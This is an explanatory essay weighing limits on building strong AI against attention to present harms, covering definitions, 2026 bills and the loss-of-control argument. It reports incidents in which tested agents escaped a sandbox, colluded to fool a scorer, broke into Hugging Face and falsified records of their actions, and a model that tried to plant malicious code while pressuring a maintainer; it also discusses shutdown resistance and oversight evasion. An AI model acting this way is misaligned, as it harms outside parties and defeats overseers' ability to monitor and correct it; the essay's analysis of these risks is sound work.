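# Should there be limits on efforts to create intelligent machines, or should present harms come first?

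## What would it mean to limit the building of intelligent machines?

Limits on artificial intelligence (AI) research are laws, agreements or personal decisions that keep people from building or releasing certain machines, or make them wait. Most current proposals apply to machines that would match or outdo people at nearly every kind of thinking, because supporters fear that nobody could control such machines. Opponents answer that the danger is speculative, that limits would cost too much, or that no government could enforce them. Some critics also object that worry about future machines takes attention away from damage that AI systems already do, as when police arrest an innocent man because face-recognition software matched his photograph to a suspect's. This last objection has grown into a separate dispute.

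Loose vocabulary makes both disputes harder. "Strong AI" has two meanings, and lawmakers in London and Washington have defined "superintelligence" quite differently.

### What the words mean

Strong AI, when the term refers to ability, is a machine as capable as a person across most mental tasks. It is now called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. One such program could keep a firm's books this month and take over a paralegal's job the next. Narrow AI handles one task or a small family of tasks. The usual example is AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go and could do nothing else.

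*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for whether a machine has reached AGI, setting the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It covers ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, memory and vision. Each ability counts for 10% of the score and is measured with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its 2025 successor, GPT-5, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The researchers warn against relying on the total, since a system that scored 90% overall but had no memory would still be badly hampered. OpenAI's charter instead requires AGI to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", so a machine could meet one standard and fail the other.

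Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all mental tasks. A system that out-reasoned the best physicists, lawyers and military planners, each in their own field, would qualify. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word in roughly this sense in 2014, but proposed laws define it differently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, two members of the US Congress, includes systems that only "match" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which most people would call AGI. *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, defines it by the danger it poses. The system must be able to compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability, all on its own. Read literally, that could include a hacking program that can't do physics and exclude a docile system that far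 exceeds people in every field.

In its older sense, "strong AI" is the thesis that a computer with the right program "really is a mind" and literally understands things. Searle (1980) used the name this way in *Minds, brains, and programs*, though later writers often apply it to the machine itself. He did not object to weak AI, the more modest view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

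Searle's target was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying, such a program could answer that he did not eat it, though the story never mentions eating. To test whether the program understood the story, Searle asked readers to imagine him locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching the symbols by shape. When questions come in, he follows the rules and hands out answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer running Schank's program has nothing that he lacks in the room, so Searle concluded that it understands nothing either. Some critics replied that the whole system of man, rules and scratch paper does understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise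 everything and work outdoors, so that he contained the whole system, and he would still understand no Chinese.

Even if Searle's Chinese room argument works, it doesn't limit what a program can do, since the man in the room gives perfect answers. A system without a mind could outperform every human engineer or help someone design a pathogen, and a law against machine minds would not cover it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which draws on a 2023 review by Morris and colleagues of nine definitions, accordingly treats AGI as a matter of performance and does not require consciousness. Searle also accepted that machines can have minds. He counted brains as machines, and allowed that something else with the same causal powers might think too.

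The last three terms describe dangers. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, such as from an engineered plague that killed everyone, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. An incident in July 2026 illustrates this on a small scale. OpenAI models under test escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Fried (2026) recounts in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as the wrongful arrest described above, sexual deepfakes (fabricated sexual images of real people) and faulty decisions about welfare benefits.

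### What AI can do in December 2026

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, can now do a good deal of professional work by operating ordinary software directly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can lay out a printed circuit board, build a 3D city in a game engine and fill in a draft tax return from a wage statement, according to Fried. It also helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. It is the first model OpenAI has rated "critical" for cybersecurity, which means it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also found it harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called that decline serious.

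People disagree about whether Astra is AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, believes that the company has reached AGI, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports the views of people who doubt this. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tested Astra on its own benchmark, saw meaningful progress but declined to call it AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales is confident that people will find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

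This disagreement matters more because the American bill covers even systems that only match human abilities. If Brockman is right, a ban meant for a future machine might forbid one that is already on sale.

### Kinds of limit

Limits differ in what they restrict, in how long they last and in who imposes them.

A limit on building intelligent machines can apply to knowledge, as when a scientist declines to work out a method or a journal declines to print it. It can also apply to training, the stage at which developers run vast amounts of data through a model to build up its abilities. Rules about training can use a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which the rule applies. For example, a legislature might require permission for any training run of more than 10^26 operations. Rules can also be based on a model's ability. *AI Data Center Moratorium*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie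 Sanders, quotes a 2023 open letter whose signatories asked laboratories to stop training anything "more powerful than GPT-4". Developers can count operations in advance, but they may learn how powerful a model is only after they have built it.

A limit on deployment lets developers build a system but restricts its release and use. A limit can also apply to systems with a particular property, such as autonomy or consciousness, regardless of their size. The American bill includes some property limits too. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the capacity to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions among the bill's banned "precursor" traits. Property limits directly target what people fear, but they require a way to test for the property. Testing for consciousness looks nearly hopeless at present, and if Searle is right, observing a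 machine's behavior can never settle whether it is conscious.

Limits also differ in duration. A moratorium is a halt for a set time or until stated conditions are met, while a prohibition is a legal ban that is permanent or lasts until a later decision lifts it. The 2023 letter asked for a halt of at least six months. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI, which might take a year or never happen. A bill can also combine the two, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes one with a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on the most advanced other systems. Campaigners don't always distinguish the two terms. *Statement on Superintelligence*,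 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, asks for a "prohibition" that is in practice a moratorium with no set end date, because it could be lifted once there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.

The authority behind a limit can be one person, a company, a funder, a government or a group of governments. Four examples show how far the results differ:

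| Limit | What it restricts | How long it lasts | Who imposes it | Who can carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher's refusal | One person's knowledge and labour | Until she changes her mind | The researcher | Everyone else |
| A funding ban | Research that needs the funder's money | Until the funder's policy changes | A government or foundation | Anyone with other money |
| A licence | Training or deployment without approval | As long as the law stands | A national regulator | Licence holders, and developers abroad |
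| A treaty | Whatever the parties agree on | As long as the parties stay in | Several states | States that never joined, and cheats |

The limits further down the table cover more people, and more people have to agree to them first. The researcher can refuse right away without anyone's agreement, but her refusal changes little unless she is one of the very few who can do the work or her colleagues also refuse.

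A licence differs from the other limits because the regulator can approve a project. The American bill would set up something like this. According to Roll Call, firms would submit plans before developing advanced systems and would need final approval before releasing them to the public. A treaty binds states, so each state would still need a domestic law, very possibly a licensing law, to bind its companies. Supporters of limits often want several of these measures at once.

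### From *Erewhon* to the bills of 2026

Samuel Butler imagined a far more sweeping limit in a satirical novel of 1872. Its narrator travels to a country with almost no machinery, where he gets into trouble for owning a watch. About four hundred years earlier, a professor there had written a book to prove that machines would one day supplant the human race. His readers believed him, so they destroyed all machinery introduced in the previous 271 years and outlawed any further improvement.

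In the terms above, the Erewhonian ban is a state's permanent limit on machines and on the knowledge of how to improve them. Its oddest detail, a cutoff of 271 years reached "after a series of compromises", may be its most realistic. Anyone who sets a compute threshold today has the same trouble, because the danger doesn't start at a round number. The idea began as a newspaper article, "Darwin among the Machines". Butler recalls in *Erewhon* that he wrote it in a remote district of New Zealand.

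- 1872: Butler publishes *Erewhon*.
- 1980: Searle publishes the Chinese room argument against strong AI in the sense of mind.
- 1997: Mark Gubrud proposes an early definition of AGI.
- 2014: Bostrom publishes the book *Superintelligence*.
- March 2023: Signatories of an open letter ask AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months.
- October 2025: The Future of Life Institute publishes its statement against superintelligence.
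- March 2026: Sanders introduces the data centre bill in the US Senate.
- September 2026: Lawmakers in Britain and the United States put forward bills to ban superintelligence.

Neither of the September bills is likely to pass soon. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the British government won't support the bill before Parliament. Cappelletti thinks the American bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

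### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about whether to limit AI or address present harms first often mix up three claims. The restriction claim is that societies should restrict work towards strong AI. The priority claim is that present harms matter more than future ones and should come first. The distraction argument is that attention to existential risk from AI reduces attention to present harms, or action on them. Each needs different support. The restriction claim depends on the size of the danger and the downsides of limits. The priority claim depends partly on values. The distraction argument is about cause and effect, and a researcher could test it by counting laws, grants or news stories.

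Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced the British bill, argued for restriction in PoliticsHome because nobody will control a superintelligent AI, he wrote, if developers build it with anything like today's methods. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supports the American bill because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong", in a statement that Cappelletti quotes. Neither argument involves weighing extinction against a wrongful arrest or has any bearing on what newspapers cover.

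A lawyer whose clients lost their benefits through a software error could accept the priority claim and reject the other two. She might think that cases like theirs should get public money first, but oppose any halt to research because she hopes it will produce new medicines. She might also doubt that headlines about extinction hurt her clients, since the headlines at least keep legislators paying attention to AI.

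Someone can also make the distraction argument on its own. A political scientist could count committee hearings, find that hearings on extinction displace hearings on deepfakes, and publish the result without taking a position on which subject deserved the time or whether anyone should restrict anything.

People can also combine concerns about present harms with concerns about the future. The law that Sanders wants before data centre construction resumes would have to protect privacy, civil rights and working families as well as the future of humanity.

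If talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is hurting now, it doesn't follow that strong AI is safe or that limits on it are unwise, since a true warning can draw attention away from other problems as easily as a false one. Likewise, evidence that strong AI is dangerous wouldn't show that warnings about it are harmless to people AI is hurting today.

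## Is strong AI too dangerous to develop freely?

The case for restricting strong AI rests mainly on the fear that people would permanently lose control of it. Some of the people building it say they share that fear. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. But the signatories did not endorse a probability of extinction or a limit on research, and all three companies kept building AI. The physicist Anthony Aguirre therefore goes too far when he concludes, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), that the builders themselves do not dispute the risk.

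Later that year, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. A separate group of respondents considered only disasters in which people fail to control the AI, and their median was 10%. The second kind of disaster is included in the first, so it can't be more likely. The figures are therefore better evidence that researchers are worried than of how likely these disasters are.

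Individual estimates differ far more. The philosopher Tamlyn Hunt reports in Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks safety research might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to maybe 2%. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, dismisses it. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that at least one set of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. Because the experts disagree so much, the argument itself matters more than how many of them support each side.

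### The loss-of-control argument

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the reasoning that most advocates share. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that Aguirre heads.) With the policy conclusion added, it runs roughly like this:

1. People can build strong AI, and perhaps superintelligence after it.
2. Developers find it hard to specify exactly what they want such a system to do.
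3. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to keep running and to gather resources.
4. A capable enough system could defeat human attempts to correct it.
5. People could not undo the failure.
6. So people should not build such a system until they know how to keep control of it.

Suppose a hospital group puts a strong AI in charge of scheduling and tells it to cut waiting times. The system could do that by making it harder for patients to join the waiting list, which is not what the managers meant. King Midas made the same kind of mistake when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too.

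The system also has reasons to protect its work. If the managers switch it off for a month, waiting times will rise, so a shutdown is an obstacle, and so is any change to its instructions. More computers and a bigger budget would help it do its work. Bostrom called this pattern instrumental convergence: even without malice, systems with very different final goals would pursue the same intermediate goals, because those are useful for nearly any final goal.

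Eventually the managers notice the missing patients and try to fix the problem. But a system that plans and persuades far better than they do will have expected this. It may have doctored the figures, won over the board or copied itself to other machines. A hospital can restore a broken payroll program from a backup, but if a system like this ran the hospitals, power stations and banks and resisted correction, nobody would be able to restore anything.

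Many versions of the argument include an intelligence explosion, an idea the mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965. A machine that could design better machines would start a cycle of ever faster improvement, and people would have little time to react. This step isn't essential to the argument, since a system might also outmatch people gradually, over decades.

Aguirre says the danger comes from programs that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. AlphaGo was powerful, but it could only play Go, so nobody needed a plan for controlling it.

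### Is it too far off to matter?

The easiest way to reject the argument is to deny that strong AI is coming soon. Karpf (2026), in *A few notes on the state of AI right now*, accepts that AI isn't vaporware (a product that is advertised but never delivered), but insists that "the A.I. future ABSOLUTELY is". He complains that since about 2022 people have used "AI" to mean spam filters, frontier models and machines that don't exist, which suits the industry. One journalist who tried to avoid AI for 48 hours gave up his email because Gmail filters spam with machine learning. Karpf is right that a good spam filter is no evidence that strong AI is near; evidence about the pace of progress has to come from frontier models.

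Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked predictions about AI against 18 months of results. He included his own, which forecast faster progress than most but often still underestimated it.

| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
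| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| AI solves a major open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
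| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Forecasts over shorter periods have been less lopsided. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the median forecast in one survey for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40% against an actual 40.7%), but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. Todd notes that forecasters were also right that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment. A model can score well on a benchmark and still fail at a job that takes months, so none of this proves that strong AI is a year or two away.

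The belief that strong AI is far off is a poor reason to ignore its possible dangers, because most recent forecasting errors underestimated how quickly AI would progress. Even if strong AI is twenty years away, work on controlling it would need to start now if that work takes twenty years.

### When agents broke the rules in 2026

Until this year, advocates had to illustrate the middle of the argument mostly with thought experiments and small laboratory results. They can now cite real cases involving agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

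The largest is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI models that were being tested. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. In July OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a cybersecurity test, each supposedly isolated from the others. Some had accidentally been given impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and worked together on ways to cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

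METR found that the agents seemed mostly to be seeking information on how the test was scored, so that they could fool the automatic scorer into passing them, although early coverage described an attempt to steal the answers. They recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, but went ahead. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained successful falsification, all of it small-scale.

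Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary of the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Their behavior was an extreme form of cheating on an exam and nothing like a plan to seize power. The inquiry also had limits. OpenAI chose which dates to include and could redact non-public information, and there was so much material that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI tools that they say are often unreliable.

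The second case came from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and other models between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The worst, as AISI (2026) describes it in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, was an attempt to plant malicious code in a real software project, using fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. In a technical paper quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, AISI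 says it is unsure how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four smaller cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems after a misconfiguration connected a supposedly sealed test to the internet. Anthropic blames the models' recurring tendencies to disregard evidence that the internet was real and to pursue the task recklessly. A search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. Such behaviour is evidently rare, but four in 481 million isn't a meaningful rate, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no chance to attack anyone.

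All of this happened in tests, and each time a human error or choice made it possible. Some sceptics conclude that people should be more careful, and that nobody needs to study machine takeover. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. They reply that if every accident counts as human error when traced back far enough, the claim that human error is to blame is true but uninformative. People would also have to study the disaster scenarios to learn which errors matter most.

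### Do models misunderstand what people want?

In one respect, the Midas story fits AI less well than it used to. Midas got exactly what he asked for, but a good language model usually infers what a person means. A model asked to cut hospital waiting times will probably identify turning patients away as cheating. So perhaps developers no longer need to specify goals precisely, and can train the system to do what people intend.

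But a model can understand an intention without acting on it. After the July test, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. It also frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

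This is the strongest support for the loss-of-control argument to come out of the 2026 incidents, because it shows a model failing to act on what it can readily state. However, the targets in the reruns were simulated, so the model's conclusion was correct even when its reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues still want evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence, and the original incident supports their view because the people in it were real.

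### Would it have any drive to survive?

LeCun's best-known objection, made in a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, is that people fear intelligent machines because they imagine them as animals. He and Zador argued that evolution gave animals the urge to survive and to dominate rivals, but machines did not evolve, so they will have no such urge unless someone builds it in.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell replies that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Even without a survival instinct, a robot could try to avoid being switched off if it can predict that this would stop it from finishing its task. LeCun answered that designers would add safeguards to the objective, such as a rule that obeying a shutdown order takes priority over fetching the coffee. The dispute then returns to whether designers can write such safeguards and ensure they keep working.

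The behavior of the Hugging Face agents partly supports both LeCun and Bostrom. Greenblatt reports that some agents deliberately ended their own runs, or risked failing their tasks, to gather information for the others. An animal with a strong survival instinct would not do that, so LeCun seems right that intelligence doesn't bring such an instinct with it. Self-preservation is also absent from the reasons Greenblatt lists for joining the attack, which are learning how the scorer worked, finding solutions to particular tasks, and obtaining shared infrastructure and login credentials. But without being told to, the agents sought information and access that would serve almost any goal, as Bostrom predicted.

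Another weakness in LeCun's position is that a system can treat an interruption as one more obstacle even if nobody has built in a fear of death. OpenAI called the main model involved the "highly-persistent internal model". Customers want agents that keep going when they hit an obstacle, so developers have a strong reason to train for persistence.

### Couldn't people just switch it off?

Another group of sceptics accept that a superintelligence might have dangerous goals but think that people would get many chances to stop it. Swoboda and colleagues call this the checkpoints argument. The sceptics argue that a threatening superintelligence could arise only after humanity had passed several checkpoints, including building it, letting it control the resources it runs on, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and leaving it switched on. Because people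 can intervene at each checkpoint, the sceptics conclude that they can prevent disaster by choosing well.

The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would need people to supply its power and chips, much as people need plants to supply oxygen, so it would have reason to keep humans alive until machines ran the whole economy. Eric Schmidt, once Google's chief executive, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, though mainly from people misusing AI.

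Swoboda and colleagues doubt that checkpoints would be much use once a superintelligence exists. It could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, break into computer systems and spread copies of itself. It could also become so embedded in power grids and banks that switching it off would hurt everyone.

This reply depends heavily on a definition. If a superintelligence is by definition better than people at nearly everything, then of course it beats them at keeping itself switched on. But this doesn't show that earlier systems could do the same, and those systems may matter more. Schmidt's question has a reassuring answer if developers pass through a long period in which AI is strong enough to misbehave but too weak to get away with it, but not if that period is short.

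People have a mixed record of noticing such incidents. AISI says in its *Incident Report* that its security team discovered the incident on 28 July, the last of the four days, when it spotted unusual data leaving AISI's systems. Anthropic learned only in August of an incident from January, because its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed the relevant set. Nothing suggests that the models in either case could have stopped anyone from shutting them down. But Schmidt assumed that people would notice in time, and Anthropic took about seven months to notice the January incident.

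Pinker's most promising checkpoint comes before anyone builds a dangerous system, but it supports limits, because "Don't build one" is a limit on AI research. Swoboda and colleagues observe that the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause was a practical application of the same idea. No laboratory joined the pause. Swoboda and colleagues see two difficulties with the idea. New abilities have appeared in models without warning, so developers may not know that they are about to build something dangerous, and competing companies have reasons to play down the risk.

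### Could people learn from the first failure?

Engineers usually learn from failure. Early aircraft crashed, investigators worked out why, and later aircraft were safer. An optimist would see the July incidents the same way. For example, AISI no longer runs its cyber tests with open internet access by default.

The reply is that people would probably get only one attempt at controlling a superintelligence. Hunt argues that any method of control will work only with some probability and that a superintelligence would find any remaining flaw, so the world should stop frontier development while it debates the matter. When he put this to Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of AI safety, Leike answered that there is no perfect in the real world, only "good enough" and "not good enough".

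Leike has the stronger argument here. A limit that stays in place until AI is perfect is a permanent ban, and nobody requires bridges or vaccines to be perfect. But someone has to be able to judge whether a system is good enough, and Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this may get harder, because a model that gives invalid reasons for what it does is more difficult to monitor. Practice on today's systems helps only to the extent that the lessons apply to systems that are better at hiding their faults.

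Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion also requires that waiting would help. It would if researchers used the time to learn how to keep control of strong AI, but it may not if less careful developers carry on in the meantime. The conclusion also depends on how much a small chance of a vast disaster should count. Still, the premises don't have to be certain to justify some restraint, just as a one-in-ten chance that a new dam would burst would be enough to stop people from filling it.

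### Sixty years without an explosion

El Louadi (2025) attacks the evidence most directly in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He argues that since Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, nobody has observed sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or lethal misalignment, meaning deadly conflict between a system's goals and human interests. Human researchers came up with every major design advance between 2023 and 2025. Progress has been smooth as companies have spent more, and each gain has cost more than the last.

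El Louadi's two charts are weaker evidence than they look. One shows AI's error falling steadily from 2012 to 2025, with no sudden break. He calculated the errors from the growth in computing instead of using measured ones, and his formula assumes a smooth relationship, so the chart could not have shown a break even if one had happened. The other compares rising research spending with gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, which shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit.

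The sixty years without an intelligence explosion are also weak evidence against Good's theory. Evidence favours one theory over another only if that theory predicted it better. Good's theory predicts an explosion once machines can do AI research about as well as people, and for nearly all of those sixty years they plainly couldn't. Both El Louadi and his opponents would therefore have expected no explosion during that time.

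Part of the paper is now out of date. El Louadi finished it in November 2025, when he could still describe frontier models as narrow and lacking strategic awareness. Eight months later, METR observed one agent assign hundreds of tasks to other agents in a joint effort to fool a scorer. His claim about self-improvement has held up better, since none of the 2026 incidents involved a system that redesigned itself. He also claims that catastrophic failures have fallen by orders of magnitude year after year, but gives no figures.

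He is right that the last steps of the argument remain untested. No AI system has defeated a determined human effort to shut it down. The incidents support the claims about goals and gathering access, but the claims about overpowering people and about permanence still rest on reasoning from premises. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers examine the worst, partly because nobody knows how training produced the "motives" behind them.

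### From regulating AI to restricting research

Someone who accepts the argument might settle for rules on large training runs, such as requiring a licence above a compute threshold. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is among the works El Louadi criticises, go further. *Why a research ban?*, a page on the book's website, argues for outlawing research into more powerful and efficient AI methods, including the publication of new algorithms.

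A compute threshold works because dangerous training needs huge, conspicuous data centres, but better algorithms can produce the same ability with fewer operations. If a dangerous system takes 10^26 operations today and methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, then after *n* years it takes 10^26 / *g*^*n*. A graphics card that performs 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 32,000 years for the run today. If methods improved threefold every year, the same card could do it in a little over six months ten years from now.

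Actual progress may not match that projection. An improvement that works in a giant data centre may do little for a small machine, and no one knows whether a threefold yearly gain could last a decade. A single card also lacks the memory to train a very large model. But the trend is hard to dispute, and a single discovery can accelerate it. The page's example is a 2017 paper whose algorithm made it practical to train useful language models on specialised chips. If people could ever train powerful AI on ordinary consumer hardware, governments would have to monitor far more people, and their controls would fail sooner.

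*Why a research ban?* concedes that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private. It estimates that a ban on publishing might deter 99.9% of people, leaving the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. That percentage is a guess, and it doesn't settle whether states could enforce such a ban.

A ban on better algorithms would also be far more restrictive than a licence. A threshold leaves most researchers alone, but the ban would apply even to a doctoral student with one computer and a clever idea. It would block useful work too, because a method that makes a dangerous system cheaper to train will usually do the same for a program that reads X-rays. Lawmakers would have to give up some useful work to prevent the dangerous kind, or find a way to tell them apart before anyone has done the research.

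## Are there reasons for limits besides loss of control?

Yudkowsky and Soares would ban new algorithms because they fear machines that nobody can control. Others want limits even on machines that do exactly what their owners tell them. An obedient program could still sentence a defendant, or explain to a murderer how to grow a virus. It might also be able to suffer, and most of the people whose lives it changed would never have agreed to it.

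### Work that calls for wisdom

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, released ELIZA, one of the first chatbots. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and turning the user's remarks into questions. A user who complained about "everybody" might get the reply "Who in particular are you thinking of?" Weizenbaum explained how the program worked, but people confided in it anyway. He was dismayed that short sessions could "induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Berry, 2023, *The Limits of Computation*).

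Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum argued that people should keep some tasks away from computers even if computers can do them. He wrote that computers can make judicial decisions, and may sometimes make correct ones, but always "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". The passage, quoted in *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024), ends with the advice that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

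More intelligent machines would not refute Weizenbaum's argument for limits, because he never denied that machines could be intelligent. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, his answer to a hostile review, Weizenbaum (1976) repeats that he sees no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could reach. He thought a computer would still be alien to people in some matters because it would not have lived a human life. A judge who sentences a young father, for example, may have raised children herself, and the prisoner can demand her reasons and appeal against them. Weizenbaum warned in 1972 that when a machine decides, no human is responsible for the result and nobody has a basis for challenging it.

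Weizenbaum argued that researchers should refuse two kinds of project. The first is any project that ought to disgust a civilised person, such as connecting an animal's brain and visual system to a computer. The second is any project with irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee, unless it meets a pressing need that people can't easily meet in another way. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, agrees that people should debate the ethics of science, but he finds Weizenbaum's criteria a weak basis for that debate.

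Speech recognition was Weizenbaum's own example of an application to avoid. *And finally …*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide, lists his worries that it might cost too much even for a large hospital, that the navy might use it to control ships, and that someone might build machines to monitor telephone calls. He was wrong about the cost, since any phone can now do it, and deaf people use it for live captions. His worry about telephone calls was justified, because documents that Edward Snowden leaked show that America's National Security Agency learned to turn intercepted calls into searchable text. A committee applying the test in 1976 would have found the wiretaps easier to predict than the captions, and might well have stopped both.

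The hostile reviewer was John McCarthy of Stanford, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) asked how "a poor AI graduate student" could be sure that his research wasn't obscene, the word Weizenbaum had used for the first kind of project. He also asked whether a computer psychiatrist would be immoral if its developers tested it for effectiveness and side effects with the usual precautions of medicine. Weizenbaum had already argued that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" some disorders while harming the patient, and that treatment by machine would teach patients to see themselves as objects. McCarthy answered that an operation which destroys part of someone's personality hasn't cured anyone. If McCarthy is right, ordinary testing should catch much of the damage that Weizenbaum feared.

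In a test of this kind reported in 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College randomly assigned 210 adults with mental health problems to use a chatbot called Therabot or join a waiting list. Among those with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51% in the chatbot group, much more than on the waiting list. People on a waiting list get no treatment, so the trial doesn't show how Therabot compares with a human therapist. The trial also couldn't measure what worried Weizenbaum most, a slow change in what people think a person is. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* discusses an AI company employee who had never tried therapy but guessed that talking to her firm's chatbot "is probably it".

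McCarthy is more convincing about therapy, where patients can usually leave if it isn't helping. Weizenbaum's case is much stronger for sentencing, because a convict can't leave and some person ought to be accountable for a decision to lock somebody up. But his argument mostly supports limits on what people use AI for. A country could keep machines out of its courts and still let companies build strong AI.

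### Knowledge that is too dangerous to have

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wanted to limit knowledge itself. In 1998 he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil tell John Searle that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle replied that this couldn't happen because the robots couldn't be conscious. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) worried less about whether such machines would be conscious than about what they and other new technologies could do.

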